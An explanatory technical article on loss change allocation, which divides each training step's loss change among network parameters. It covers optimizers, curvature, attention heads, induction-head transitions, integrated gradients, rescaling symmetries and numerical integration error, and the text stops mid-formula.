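# Loss change allocation across layers and attention heads during training

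## Loss, layers, attention heads and abrupt changes in training

Loss change allocation (LCA) is a method for measuring which parts of a neural network account for its learning at each training step. It divides the change in the network's error over that step among the network's adjustable numbers, so that the shares add up to the whole change. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced the method at Uber AI in *LCA* and applied it to small image classifiers. Later researchers adapted it to language models, where summing the shares by layer or attention head might show when and where a model acquires an ability.

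### Parameters, loss and gradient

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on some body of data. A language model reads a text up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth, and zero if it was 1. The loss on a dataset is the average over its tokens.

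The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one slope per parameter. If the slope for a parameter $w$ is 0.5, then raising $w$ by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005 nats, and lowering it by 0.01 brings the loss down by about as much. Gradient descent moves every parameter against its slope:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta g$$

Here $g$ is the slope and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets how far the parameter moves for a given slope.

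Calculating slopes on the whole training set at every step would take too much computation, so practitioners use a small random portion, called a mini-batch. This procedure is usually called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016) gives 50 to 256 examples as the common range for a mini-batch. *Fundamentals of Regression* (2025) works through a case with 1,000 examples in batches of 100, where one pass over the data takes ten updates. A mini-batch slope is right on average, but at any particular step it can be far off and even have the wrong sign. Lan and colleagues therefore use the mini-batch gradient to make each update and the gradient on the whole training set to judge what the update did.

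### One update under three optimizers

Take a parameter at 2.000 with a mini-batch slope of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. Plain SGD moves it to 1.950.

Momentum replaces the current slope in the update with a running average of slopes. *Gradient Descent based Optimization Algorithms for Deep Learning Models Training* (2019) defines the new average as $\rho$ times the old one plus $(1-\rho)$ times the current slope. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9, the old average is −0.3 and the current slope is 0.5. The new average is 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.22, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter rises from 2 to 2.022. If the slope over the whole training set is also 0.5, this step raises the loss by about 0.011 nats. Momentum can keep moving a parameter in the wrong direction for some time after the slope changes sign. *Introducing LCA* (Zhou, Liu and Lan, 2019) puts the average age of the gradients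 behind a step at nine iterations when momentum is 0.9.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed the optimizer that *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts among the most common in deep learning. Adam keeps one running average of the slopes, $m$, and another of their squares, $v$. Both start at zero, so Adam scales them up in the early steps to remove the bias this causes. *eagle* (2025) writes the update as

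$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where the hats mark the rescaled averages and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the very first step, with a slope of 0.5 and the usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999, $m$ is 0.05 and rescales to 0.5, while $v$ is 0.00025 and rescales to 0.25. The fraction comes to 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the parameter moves by exactly the learning rate. A parameter with a slope of 0.005 would move almost exactly as far. Under Adam, then, a steep slope does not imply a large movement, and anyone who wants to know what a parameter contributed has to look at both.

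### Curvature

The slope of the loss at a point describes the loss only near that point. Suppose the loss is $w^2$ and a parameter starts at $w = 1$, where the loss is 1 and the slope is 2. With a learning rate of 0.25, gradient descent moves the parameter to 0.5. Slope times movement predicts a change of 2 × (−0.5) = −1, but the loss changes by only −0.75 because the slope shrinks along the way. With a learning rate of 1, the parameter moves past the minimum to −1, and the loss is unchanged despite a predicted change of −4. With a learning rate of 1.1, the parameter moves to −1.2, and the loss rises by 0.44 instead of falling by the predicted 4.4.

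Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as the parameter moves. In this valley it is 2 everywhere, and the error of the estimate from the starting slope is half the curvature times the square of the movement, so a step half as long has a quarter of the error. A real network has a curvature for every pair of parameters, since moving one parameter also changes the slopes of others. The Hessian matrix is the table of these curvatures. Lan and colleagues found that curvature often made the estimate from the starting slope inaccurate in the networks they trained in 2019.

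### Inside a transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers. An embedding table turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and this vector begins the residual stream: one running vector per position in the text, to which every later part of the network adds its output. A last matrix turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Between the two lies a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks compute, write the standard layer in two lines, leaving out some rescaling operations:

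$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

The first line is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices. The query and key matrices roughly determine where a head reads. They turn the vector at every position into a query and a key, and the head gives a large weight to earlier positions whose keys match the current position's query. The value and output matrices roughly determine what the head copies. The value matrix extracts the information to carry over, and the output matrix turns the weighted average of these values back into a vector of length $d$, which is added to the stream.

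Software usually stores the query matrices of all heads as one large matrix, and does the same for the key, value and output matrices, so each head is a set of slices from these four matrices. Suppose $d$ is 512 and the layer has eight heads of width 64. Each head then has 64 rows of the query, key and value matrices and 64 columns of the output matrix, for a total of 4 × 64 × 512 = 131,072 parameters. In some newer designs, such as grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values, so those slices belong to no single head.

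The second line is the feed-forward block, or MLP. It processes each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a wide matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to length $d$. With an inner width of 2,048, the block in this example has about 2.1 million parameters, twice as many as the eight heads together.

### Induction heads, an example of a transition

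A transition is an abrupt change in what a model can do, or in how it computes, within a small part of training. Many authors call this a "phase transition", a term that has a stricter meaning in physics. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that some of these changes reflect phase transitions in the strict statistical sense, but acknowledges that experiments on finite networks alone cannot establish this.

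The best-studied case is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Anna Kowalska" and later "Anna" again, the head raises the probability of "Kowalska". This requires two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Kowalska" also contains information about "Anna". At the second "Anna", the induction head uses that information to find "Kowalska" and copy it.

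*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) tracks how much models benefit from longer text by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, the benefit was under 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. Single-layer models showed none of these changes, as expected if the ability needs two heads in sequence.

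Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause. For the large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence, with only about 15 saved checkpoints to compare. Their experiments on small models are more convincing. When they changed the architecture so that a key could include the preceding token, one-layer models also acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain.

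A sudden jump during training can be an artefact of measurement. Exact-match scoring, for instance, gives no credit until the whole answer is right, so steady improvement can look sudden. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Such artefacts are only a minor concern here, because a difference between two losses has no all-or-nothing threshold.

An abrupt fall in the loss need not mean that any one part of the network changed abruptly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models to label an image by matching it to one of two labelled examples. The loss stayed for a while at 0.69 nats, the loss from guessing between two labels, and then fell almost to zero. By holding chosen internal signals fixed throughout training, they identified three sub-circuits that each develop smoothly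 and whose interaction may produce the sudden drop. Several heads also contributed to the task, and removing the strongest of the eight in the second layer lowered the trained model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small model to 19 effective parameters and traced the drop to three of them. Training went nearly the same way when only those three were trained.

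Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined checkpoints of three larger models, each with about a billion active parameters. Roughly two thirds of the induction heads present at the end of training already existed after the first 0.3 to 2 percent of it. But many other early induction heads later lost that role, and only about a third of the heads identified at either point were identified at both. The timing is also coarse. OLMoE, one of the three models, already had induction heads in its earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so that run cannot show how quickly they formed.

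### How a smooth total hides separate drops

The bump that Olsson and colleagues saw is unusual, since most of a typical loss curve is smooth. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) point out that a smooth curve can be the sum of many abrupt ones, an observation they credit to Saxe and colleagues (2019). They use a modified form of LCA to look for the hidden drops.

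Two S-shaped (sigmoid) curves are enough to see the effect. Suppose the loss consists of two parts, each worth 1 nat before the model has learned the relevant skill:

$$L_A(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(t-1000)/100}}, \qquad L_B(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(t-1250)/100}}$$

Each part falls from 0.92 to 0.08 within 500 steps, A around step 1,000 and B around step 1,250.

| Training step | Loss from skill A | Loss from skill B | Total loss |
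|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.42 |
| 1,125 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 1,250 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1,500 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The total loss across the two skills falls in one smooth descent. It falls fastest at step 1,125, when neither skill is improving at its own top speed, so someone who saw only the total would report a single transition at the wrong step. With twenty such curves, each falling by 0.1 nats and spaced 250 steps apart, the total has no distinct drop. Through the middle of the run it falls by 0.0004 nats per step, steady to within about 1 percent. A smooth loss curve can therefore hide abrupt drops, though it can also be smooth because the underlying learning is gradual.

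The loss curve also omits detail within a single step. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one update takes the loss from 1.85 to 1.84. One layer might account for the entire drop while the rest contribute nothing, or half the network might push the loss up while the other half pushes it down slightly more. The curve shows the same drop of 0.01 in both cases, so it can't show which parameters' movement accounted for it.

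## How one step's loss change is divided among parameters

A network with $K$ parameters corresponds to a point in a space of $K$ dimensions, and training moves that point from a start $\theta_0$ to an end $\theta_T$. For a function of one variable, multiplying the slope by each small movement and adding up the products gives the total change in the function. The fundamental theorem for line integrals extends this rule to paths through any number of dimensions, and Lan and colleagues derive the allocation from it:

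$$L(\theta_T)-L(\theta_0)=\int_C \nabla L(\theta)\cdot d\theta$$

Here $C$ is a path between the two points and $\nabla L$ is the gradient. The dot product multiplies each parameter's slope by that parameter's movement and adds the results, so the right-hand side is a sum with one term per parameter. Keeping these terms separate splits the loss change among the parameters. In the limit of ever smaller movements, a sum of this kind is a path integral.

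$L$ is the loss on the whole training set. Lan and colleagues chose it over the loss on held-out data because they wanted to measure training separately from whether the network memorizes or generalizes.

The theorem holds for any path from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$. Lan and colleagues take the path that the optimizer took, which consists of $T$ separate jumps. If a straight line joins the parameters before a jump to the parameters after it, the change in loss at step $t$ is

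$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L(\theta_t)=\sum_{i} A_{t,i},\qquad A_{t,i}=\Delta_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_t+s\Delta)\,ds$$

where $\Delta=\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t$ is the movement in that step. The allocation $A_{t,i}$ is thus the movement of parameter $i$ times the average of its slope along the way. The first-order estimate uses the slope at the start of the step in place of the average. Lan and colleagues write the allocation in that form and then correct it for curvature with slopes from further along the step.

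### A step with two parameters

Suppose the loss on the training set is $L(u,v)=u^2+uv+v^2$, an invented function simple enough to check by hand. The parameters start at $u=1$ and $v=0.5$, where the loss is 1.75. The slopes are $2u+v=2.5$ for $u$ and $u+2v=2$ for $v$, so lowering either parameter slightly would lower the loss.

The optimizer uses slopes estimated from a mini-batch. Suppose these are 2 for $u$ and −1 for $v$, so the sign for $v$ is wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, $u$ falls to 0.8 and $v$ rises to 0.6. The loss is now 1.48, a change of −0.27. At the new point the true slopes are 2.2 and 2.0. For a quadratic loss, the slopes change evenly along a straight line, so the average slopes are halfway between their start and end values, at 2.35 and 2.0.

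| | $u$ | $v$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start | 2.5 | 2.0 | |
| Movement | −0.2 | +0.1 | |
| First-order estimate | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Allocation | −0.47 | +0.20 | −0.27 |
| Loss after the step, minus loss with this movement undone | −0.48 | +0.19 | −0.29 |

In Lan and colleagues' terms, $u$ helped by 0.47 and $v$ hurt by 0.20. The allocations sum exactly to the change in the loss and have the same units, which is why Lan and colleagues call the measure "grounded".

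The sign of an allocation shows whether the change in a parameter raised or lowered the loss. In this example, a noisy mini-batch caused the change in $v$ to raise the loss, and momentum or too long a step can do the same. A parameter's allocation is zero if the parameter does not move or if the slope of the loss with respect to it is zero along the step.

Allocations can also be summed across parameters and steps. A run of $T$ steps yields a table of $T\times K$ numbers, and the sum of any block is the part of the loss change credited to those parameters over those steps. For a head with 131,072 parameters, a block spanning 1,000 steps has about 131 million entries. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) uses such sums over a stretch of training and calls them "interval LCA". Since the loss is an average over examples, each entry can also be split by example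 or by class.

Adding up the allocations of a component's parameters also discards information. If $u$ and $v$ formed one component, its allocation would be −0.27, which hides the 0.20 that $v$ added to the loss. When a component's allocation is near zero, its parameters may have had little effect on the loss, or some may have lowered it about as much as others raised it.

### Movement, gradient size, Fisher information and ablation

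Several older measures also assign a number to each parameter or layer and are easily mistaken for allocation. One is the distance a parameter moves, which leaves out the slope of the loss. In the worked step, $v$ moved half as far as $u$, but that distance doesn't show that $v$ moved in a direction that raised the loss. A parameter on a flat stretch of the loss can also move a long way without changing the loss.

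The gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, doesn't account for how the parameters move. Under plain gradient descent on the full training set, though, each parameter moves by $-\eta g$, so its first-order estimate is $-\eta g^2$, and the estimate for a layer is $-\eta$ times the square of that layer's gradient norm. A parameter could then increase the loss only through curvature. With mini-batches, momentum or Adam, this relation between allocation and gradient norm no longer holds in general.

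Fisher information measures how sharply the model's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in a parameter. It is the average of squared slopes of the log-probability, so it is never negative, and it describes sensitivity at one point rather than the effect of moving the parameter. Lan and colleagues object that it depends on the scale of the weights. For example, if two successive layers have a ReLU between them, which sets negative numbers to zero and passes positive ones through, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's leaves every output unchanged. But this halves the slopes for the first layer's weights and doubles them for the second's, so the Fisher information falls to a quarter in the first layer and quadruples in the second.

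Ablation removes a component from a trained network, often by setting it to zero, and measures how much worse the network performs. This shows what the network depends on at that moment. A matrix that stays at its random starting values throughout training has an allocation of zero, yet removing it could ruin the network's performance.

Even an ablation that only undoes a movement gives a different answer, as the last row of the table shows. Returning $u$ to 1 while keeping $v$ at 0.6 raises the loss by 0.48, and the effects measured this way for the two parameters add up to −0.29 instead of −0.27. The term $uv$ links the parameters, and each comparison counts that link in full. The difference disappears without such links or curvature. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) proves that removing inputs and integrating slopes give identical credit in a linear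 model if zero stands for an absent input.

A positive allocation also does not imply that training would have gone better if the parameter had not moved. Zhou and colleagues describe a first layer whose total allocation over a whole run was positive. Freezing that layer did not lower the final loss, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less.

### Synaptic Intelligence, the same integral with another purpose

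*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) split the path integral of the gradient among parameters two years before the name LCA appeared. It added a minus sign so that movements that lower the loss count as positive. The goal was to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses its ability at an old one. During each task, the method keeps a running total $\omega$ of slope times movement for every parameter. When the next task begins, it penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most.

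The total is not yet the penalty. Zenke and colleagues divide it by the square of the distance $\delta$ that the parameter travelled during the task:

$$\Omega=\frac{\omega}{\delta^2+\xi}$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. A parameter that lowered the loss by 0.1 while moving 0.5 scores about 0.4, and one that moved only 0.1 for the same reduction scores about 10. The penalty is $\Omega$ times the square of any later change, so moving a parameter all the way back adds a penalty about equal to the loss reduction from its original movement. For a simple bowl-shaped loss with no links between parameters, the score is proportional to the curvature. $\Omega$ therefore measures stiffness, and the scores of different parameters do not add up to a loss change.

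Elastic weight consolidation, a related method by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, computes its penalties from the Fisher information at the end of a task. Zenke and colleagues say the main difference is that their method uses the whole training trajectory.

*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out that, under gradient descent, each parameter's running total requires only the sum of its own squared updates. This is the case above in which allocation matches the squared gradient norm, so no total can be negative. A recent version of the method, in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), sets negative importance to zero so that one task cannot weaken the protection of earlier ones. This is sensible for a penalty, but it removes the distinction between parameters that reduced the loss and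 those that increased it.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles that of Zenke and colleagues. The main difference is the gradient used to evaluate each update. Zenke and colleagues multiply the update by a noisy mini-batch gradient, which they say tends to overestimate a parameter's contribution. Lan and colleagues also correct for curvature and keep the sign of each contribution, because they use the numbers to observe training rather than to steer it.

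### Cost sharing and integrated gradients

Economists had already studied how to divide a change among several causes. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The problem is to determine how much of that increase is due to the price.

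Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values assigns 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, more than the actual change of 86. The first-order estimate in LCA also fails to add up to the actual change, though it uses the slopes at the start. Averaging the slopes along the straight line from the old values to the new ones gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which do add up to 86. This is the Aumann-Shapley method, named after Aumann and Shapley's 1974 work.

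Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, brought it to neural networks as integrated gradients. Their aim was to explain a single prediction by dividing it among the input features, such as the pixels of an image. The share of feature $i$ is

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+s(x-x')\bigr)\,ds$$

where $F$ is the network's output, $x$ the input and $x'$ a neutral baseline, such as a black image. They show why a single slope is not enough with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. At an input on the flat part the slope is zero, and a method that looks only there gives the input no credit for the rise.

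One step of LCA uses the same formula as integrated gradients, with parameters in place of pixels and the loss in place of the prediction. In integrated gradients, the straight line from the black image to the photograph is only a way to divide credit, since no actual process follows it. In LCA, the points are the parameter values the optimizer reached during training, and only the straight line between successive points is a convention.

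Some arguments support that convention. Sundararajan and colleagues list conditions for a fair division: the shares add up to the total, a variable with no influence gets nothing, the shares for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of each function's shares, and networks that compute the same function get the same shares. They cite a theorem by Friedman that only path methods, which integrate slopes along a path, satisfy all of these conditions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) refines the claim, noting that averages over several paths also satisfy them and that the theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no variable reverses direction.

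Sundararajan and colleagues identify the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal credit to two variables with identical roles and identical values. This supports using a straight line within one optimizer step, but not across a whole run, in which parameters repeatedly reverse direction.

### The same endpoints, a different split

The total change in the loss depends only on where the parameters start and end, but its division among them depends on the path they take. As a made-up example, suppose the loss is $L=-xy$ and both parameters go from 0 to 1. The loss falls from 0 to −1, and its slope is $-y$ for $x$ and $-x$ for $y$.

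| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Allocation of $x$ | Allocation of $y$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ moves first, then $y$ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $y$ moves first, then $x$ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both move together, along the diagonal | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

If $x$ moves first, while $y$ is still zero, the loss does not change and $x$ gets no credit. But moving $x$ makes the loss sensitive to $y$, so $y$ gets all the credit when it moves. Because allocation does not credit a parameter for making another parameter's movement effective, a burst of loss change in one component may not show where the underlying change happened.

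Parameters can also accumulate credit over a run that ends where it started. Suppose the parameters move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with $x$ moving first, and then return along the diagonal. Both parameters and the loss end at zero, but the return adds 0.5 to each parameter's total, so $x$ finishes with +0.5 and $y$ with −0.5.

Averaging over every order in which the variables might move avoids having to choose a route. Sun and Sundararajan call this the Shapley-Shubik method. For $-xy$, the average of the two orders gives each variable −0.5, the same as the diagonal. They prove that the method agrees with the straight line when the function is a sum of products of distinct variables and functions of a single variable. For all other functions, the two can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the smaller of two numbers, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. The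 straight line gives all the credit to the number that reaches only 1, while the average over orders splits it evenly. They concede that a preference for either answer is "somewhat subjective".

*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) treats this freedom as a serious problem for explaining predictions, because the path strongly affects which pixels get credit. LCA has less freedom because the training run fixes the points it connects with lines. In the earlier step, moving $u$ first allocates −0.46 to $u$ and +0.19 to $v$, moving $v$ first allocates −0.48 and +0.21, and the straight line gives values exactly midway between these. If both parameters moved half as far, the gap between the two orders would shrink to a quarter, so the choice of line within a step matters little when steps are short. The order of events over thousands of steps can matter a great deal,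 but the run determines that order.

### Credit without a change in the function

Requiring equivalent networks to give equal shares makes sense for pixels, which exist independently of the network. Parameters are part of the network's implementation, and many parameter settings compute the same function. Moving between such settings doesn't change the output, but it can still allocate nonzero loss change to individual parameters.

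Another invented example shows how. Let a model multiply its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with the loss $L=(ab-1)^2/2$. Suppose $ab$ stays at 0.5 while $a$ grows by a factor of $e^{0.1}$, about 10.5 percent, and $b$ shrinks to match. The model computes the same function throughout and the loss stays at 0.125. The slope for $a$ is $(ab-1)b$, so its allocation is

$$A_a=\int (ab-1)\,b\,da=(ab-1)\,ab\int\frac{da}{a}=(-0.5)\times 0.5\times 0.1=-0.025$$

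The same calculation for $b$ gives +0.025. The two allocations add up to zero, as they must, but $a$ appears to have helped and $b$ to have hurt. The size of these allocations has no upper limit. If $a$ grew by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), its allocation would be −0.25, twice the model's remaining loss.

No optimizer would follow exactly this route. The loss has no slope along it, so gradient descent with very small steps would not move in that direction. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) makes the same observation about attention weights and adds that momentum and adaptive optimizers can move along such directions. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with ever smaller steps, holds $a^2-b^2$ constant in this example. Numerical tests in *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) suggest that, in the corresponding limit of Adam, a product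 of two matrices has no such conserved quantity unless both matrices are single numbers.

In ordinary learning steps, the division of credit can also differ between parameter settings that compute the same function. Here the function depends only on the product $ab$, which is the same for $a=b=0.707$ and for $a=2$, $b=0.25$. A small gradient descent step from the equal values credits half of the improvement to each parameter. From the unequal values, the slopes are −0.125 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, so $a$ gets only 1/65 of the credit. Adam's first step from the unequal values moves both parameters equally far, so $a$ gets 1/9.

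Doubling every value of $a$ in the record of a finished run is only a change of units, and it leaves the allocation the same because the slopes halve while the movements double. But an optimizer that starts from the doubled weights follows a different path. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, proves this for the standard optimizers, including gradient descent and AdamW, the version of Adam common in training language models.

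Kim also measured how this kind of rescaling affects later training. In seven pairs of runs with a model of 124 million parameters, he multiplied one matrix and divided its partner by the same factor, using larger factors in deeper layers, and resumed training with a fresh optimizer. The rescaling changed the loss on held-out text by less than 0.0001. After 5,000 more steps, the rescaled models had an average perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 24.6, compared with 20.8 for the untouched ones. The rescaling was deliberate and large, but it shows that moving the parameters can leave the model's function intact and still affect later learning.

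### Why query and key matrices share this freedom

An attention head uses its query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ only to compute a score for each pair of positions. For positions with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, leaving out a constant factor and any added bias terms, the score is

$$(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j)=x_i^\top\,W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j$$

The scores depend only on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, just as only $ab$ mattered earlier, so doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every score unchanged. Morrow proves more generally that replacing $W_Q$ by $SW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $S^{-\top}W_K$ gives the same product for any invertible matrix $S$. This result also appears in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists the same symmetry for the value and output matrices.

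In a head of width 64, $S$ has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, each corresponding to a direction in which the query and key matrices can move without changing the scores. In the earlier example, with vectors of length 512, these matrices contain 65,536 parameters, so one sixteenth of their directions leave the scores unchanged. Morrow estimates that rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode word order by rotating queries and keys, reduce the 4,096 directions to 64. The simple exchange of scale still leaves the scores unchanged under rotation, and Kim uses it in models with rotary embeddings.

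This exchange occurs in practice. Kim found that in Pythia 410M, a public language model, the sizes of the query and key matrices drifted apart during training, by a factor of up to about six in deep layers. That factor alone doesn't determine how much allocation the drift produced, which also depends on the slopes at the time. Still, the drift is a reason to distrust a comparison between a query matrix and its own key matrix.

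Summing credit over a head's query and key matrices is safer because credit from a pure exchange of scale between them cancels, as −0.025 and +0.025 did. In grouped-query attention, however, several heads share a key matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that the query matrices of all heads in a group must change together to offset a change in the shared key matrix. Credit exchanged between the heads and that matrix therefore cancels only in the sum over the whole group.

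This effect doesn't change layer totals in a transformer, because every pair that Kim lists lies within one layer. It can change them in a plain ReLU network, where scale can shift from one layer to the next, as in the example that Lan and colleagues used against Fisher information.

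## Numerical error, sampling and cost

Allocating the loss change from a training step requires an integral along the step, but a computer can evaluate the gradient at only a few points. The first-order estimate takes the least compute because it needs the gradient at only one point. Its error depends on the size of the learning rate relative to the curvature.

Take the loss $L=h\theta^2/2$, which has curvature $h$ everywhere. The slope is $h\theta$, so a gradient step moves the parameter by $-\eta h\theta$, and

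$$\text{first-order estimate}=-\eta h^2\theta^2,\qquad \text{true change}=-\eta h^2\theta^2\left(1-\frac{\eta h}{2}\right)$$

If $\eta h$ is 0.1, the estimate is about 5 percent too large. At 1, the estimate is double the true change. At 1.9, the parameter crosses the minimum to −0.9 times its old value and the loss falls by 19 percent, but the estimated fall is 20 times as large. Values near 2 occur in practice. Cohen and colleagues argued in 2021 that gradient descent on neural networks typically runs at the "edge of stability", where $\eta h$ is about 2 in the most curved direction.

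### Simpson's rule and step halving

Lan and colleagues replace the starting gradient with a weighted average of the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step:

$$\bar g=\tfrac{1}{6}\left(g_{\text{start}}+4\,g_{\text{middle}}+g_{\text{end}}\right)$$

In the example above with $h=1$ and $\theta=1$, Simpson's rule takes a weighted average of the three slopes, 1, 0.05 and −0.9. The average is 0.05, and multiplying it by the movement of −1.9 gives the true change, −0.095. The rule is exact whenever the loss along the step is a polynomial of degree four or lower. Because the end of one step is the start of the next, the rule needs two new gradients per step instead of one. Lan and colleagues also tried the trapezoid, midpoint and Boole's rules, and found that Simpson's weights worked best for the same amount of computation.

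The allocations should add up to the measured change in the loss, so "LCA: Loss Change Allocation for Neural Network Training" uses the difference to measure the error. If the error is too large, the paper adds gradients a quarter and three quarters of the way along the step and applies the integration rule to each half. It keeps halving until the error in each step's loss change is below 0.001, and keeps the cumulative error at the end of training below 1 percent.

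For a smooth loss, halving the step size in Simpson's rule cuts the error about sixteenfold. The ReLUs in these networks create kinks in the loss, which make the error shrink more slowly. If the loss is $|w|$ and $w$ moves from 1 to −0.5, the true change is −0.5. Simpson's rule gives −1.0, one halving gives −0.25 and a second gives −0.625, so the error only halves each time. Averaging over thousands of training examples helps because their kinks lie in different places.

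The check covers only the sum, so a step would still pass if the rule gave one layer 0.01 too much and another 0.01 too little.

Lan and colleagues measured the errors on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). FC is a fully connected network with three layers, and the other three networks are convolutional. The percentages compare the sum of all allocations over a run with the actual change in the loss, and a minus sign means the sum overestimated the fall.

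| Training run (2019) | Error, first-order | Error, Simpson's rule |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC, SGD without momentum | −4,250% | −0.27% |
| MNIST-FC, SGD | −171% | 0.001% |
| MNIST-FC, Adam | −75% | 0.004% |
| MNIST-LeNet, SGD | −275% | 0.02% |
| MNIST-LeNet, Adam | −499% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-ResNet, SGD | −1,190% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-ResNet, Adam | −924% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-AllCNN, SGD | −1,372% | 0.14% |
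| CIFAR-AllCNN, Adam | −973% | 0.07% |

An error of −1,190 percent means the first-order estimates add up to almost 13 times the real fall in loss. The average error in that run was about 0.01 nats per step, but over 5,000 steps this adds up to about 51 nats, while the loss fell by about 4.3 nats. The errors accumulate because they mostly have the same sign, which Lan and colleagues connect to the loss tending to curve upwards. The run without momentum had the largest error, but it also used a learning rate of 0.5, ten times that of the MNIST-FC run with momentum.

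More recent measurements on language models show smaller errors. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained models of 135 to 600 million parameters on one classification task and then on a second, while tracking the loss on the first. They used the same integral as LCA, but divided each loss change between the current gradient and the older gradients stored by the optimizer, not among parameters. In a uniform sample of updates to two of the three models, 19 updates raised the loss on the first task by more than 0.05 nats and passed the numerical checks. In 17 of these, the slope at the start of the update accounted for most of the rise. The learning rates were at most 0.00008, compared with 0.001 to 0.005 for the 2019 runs with Adam, which probably explains much of the difference in error.

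Small errors still accumulated. Ruscio and colleagues separately tracked the part of the loss that grows when a model gives less total probability to the old answers. Over 128 updates of one model, the first-order estimates for this part added up to −0.46 nats, but it rose by 0.14. In all 13 runs that they replayed step by step, the first-order sum was too low, as in the 2019 table. In another experiment, the first-order estimate for a single update was −0.13, but the actual change was +0.29.

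Integration can also be unreliable at this scale. Ruscio and colleagues calculated 252 integrals for two of the models, and 48 failed at least one numerical check. All 48 came from Pythia 410M.

### Equal shares of an interaction

Once curvature matters, some of the loss change belongs to pairs of layers. Call two layers $a$ and $b$. With constant curvature, the slopes for $a$ at a fraction $s$ of the way along the step are $g_a+s(H_{aa}\Delta_a+H_{ab}\Delta_b)$, where $H_{ab}$ is the block of the Hessian that links the two layers. Averaging over $s$ from 0 to 1 turns $s$ into one half, so

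$$A_a=g_a\cdot\Delta_a+\tfrac12\,\Delta_a^\top H_{aa}\Delta_a+\tfrac12\,\Delta_a^\top H_{ab}\Delta_b$$

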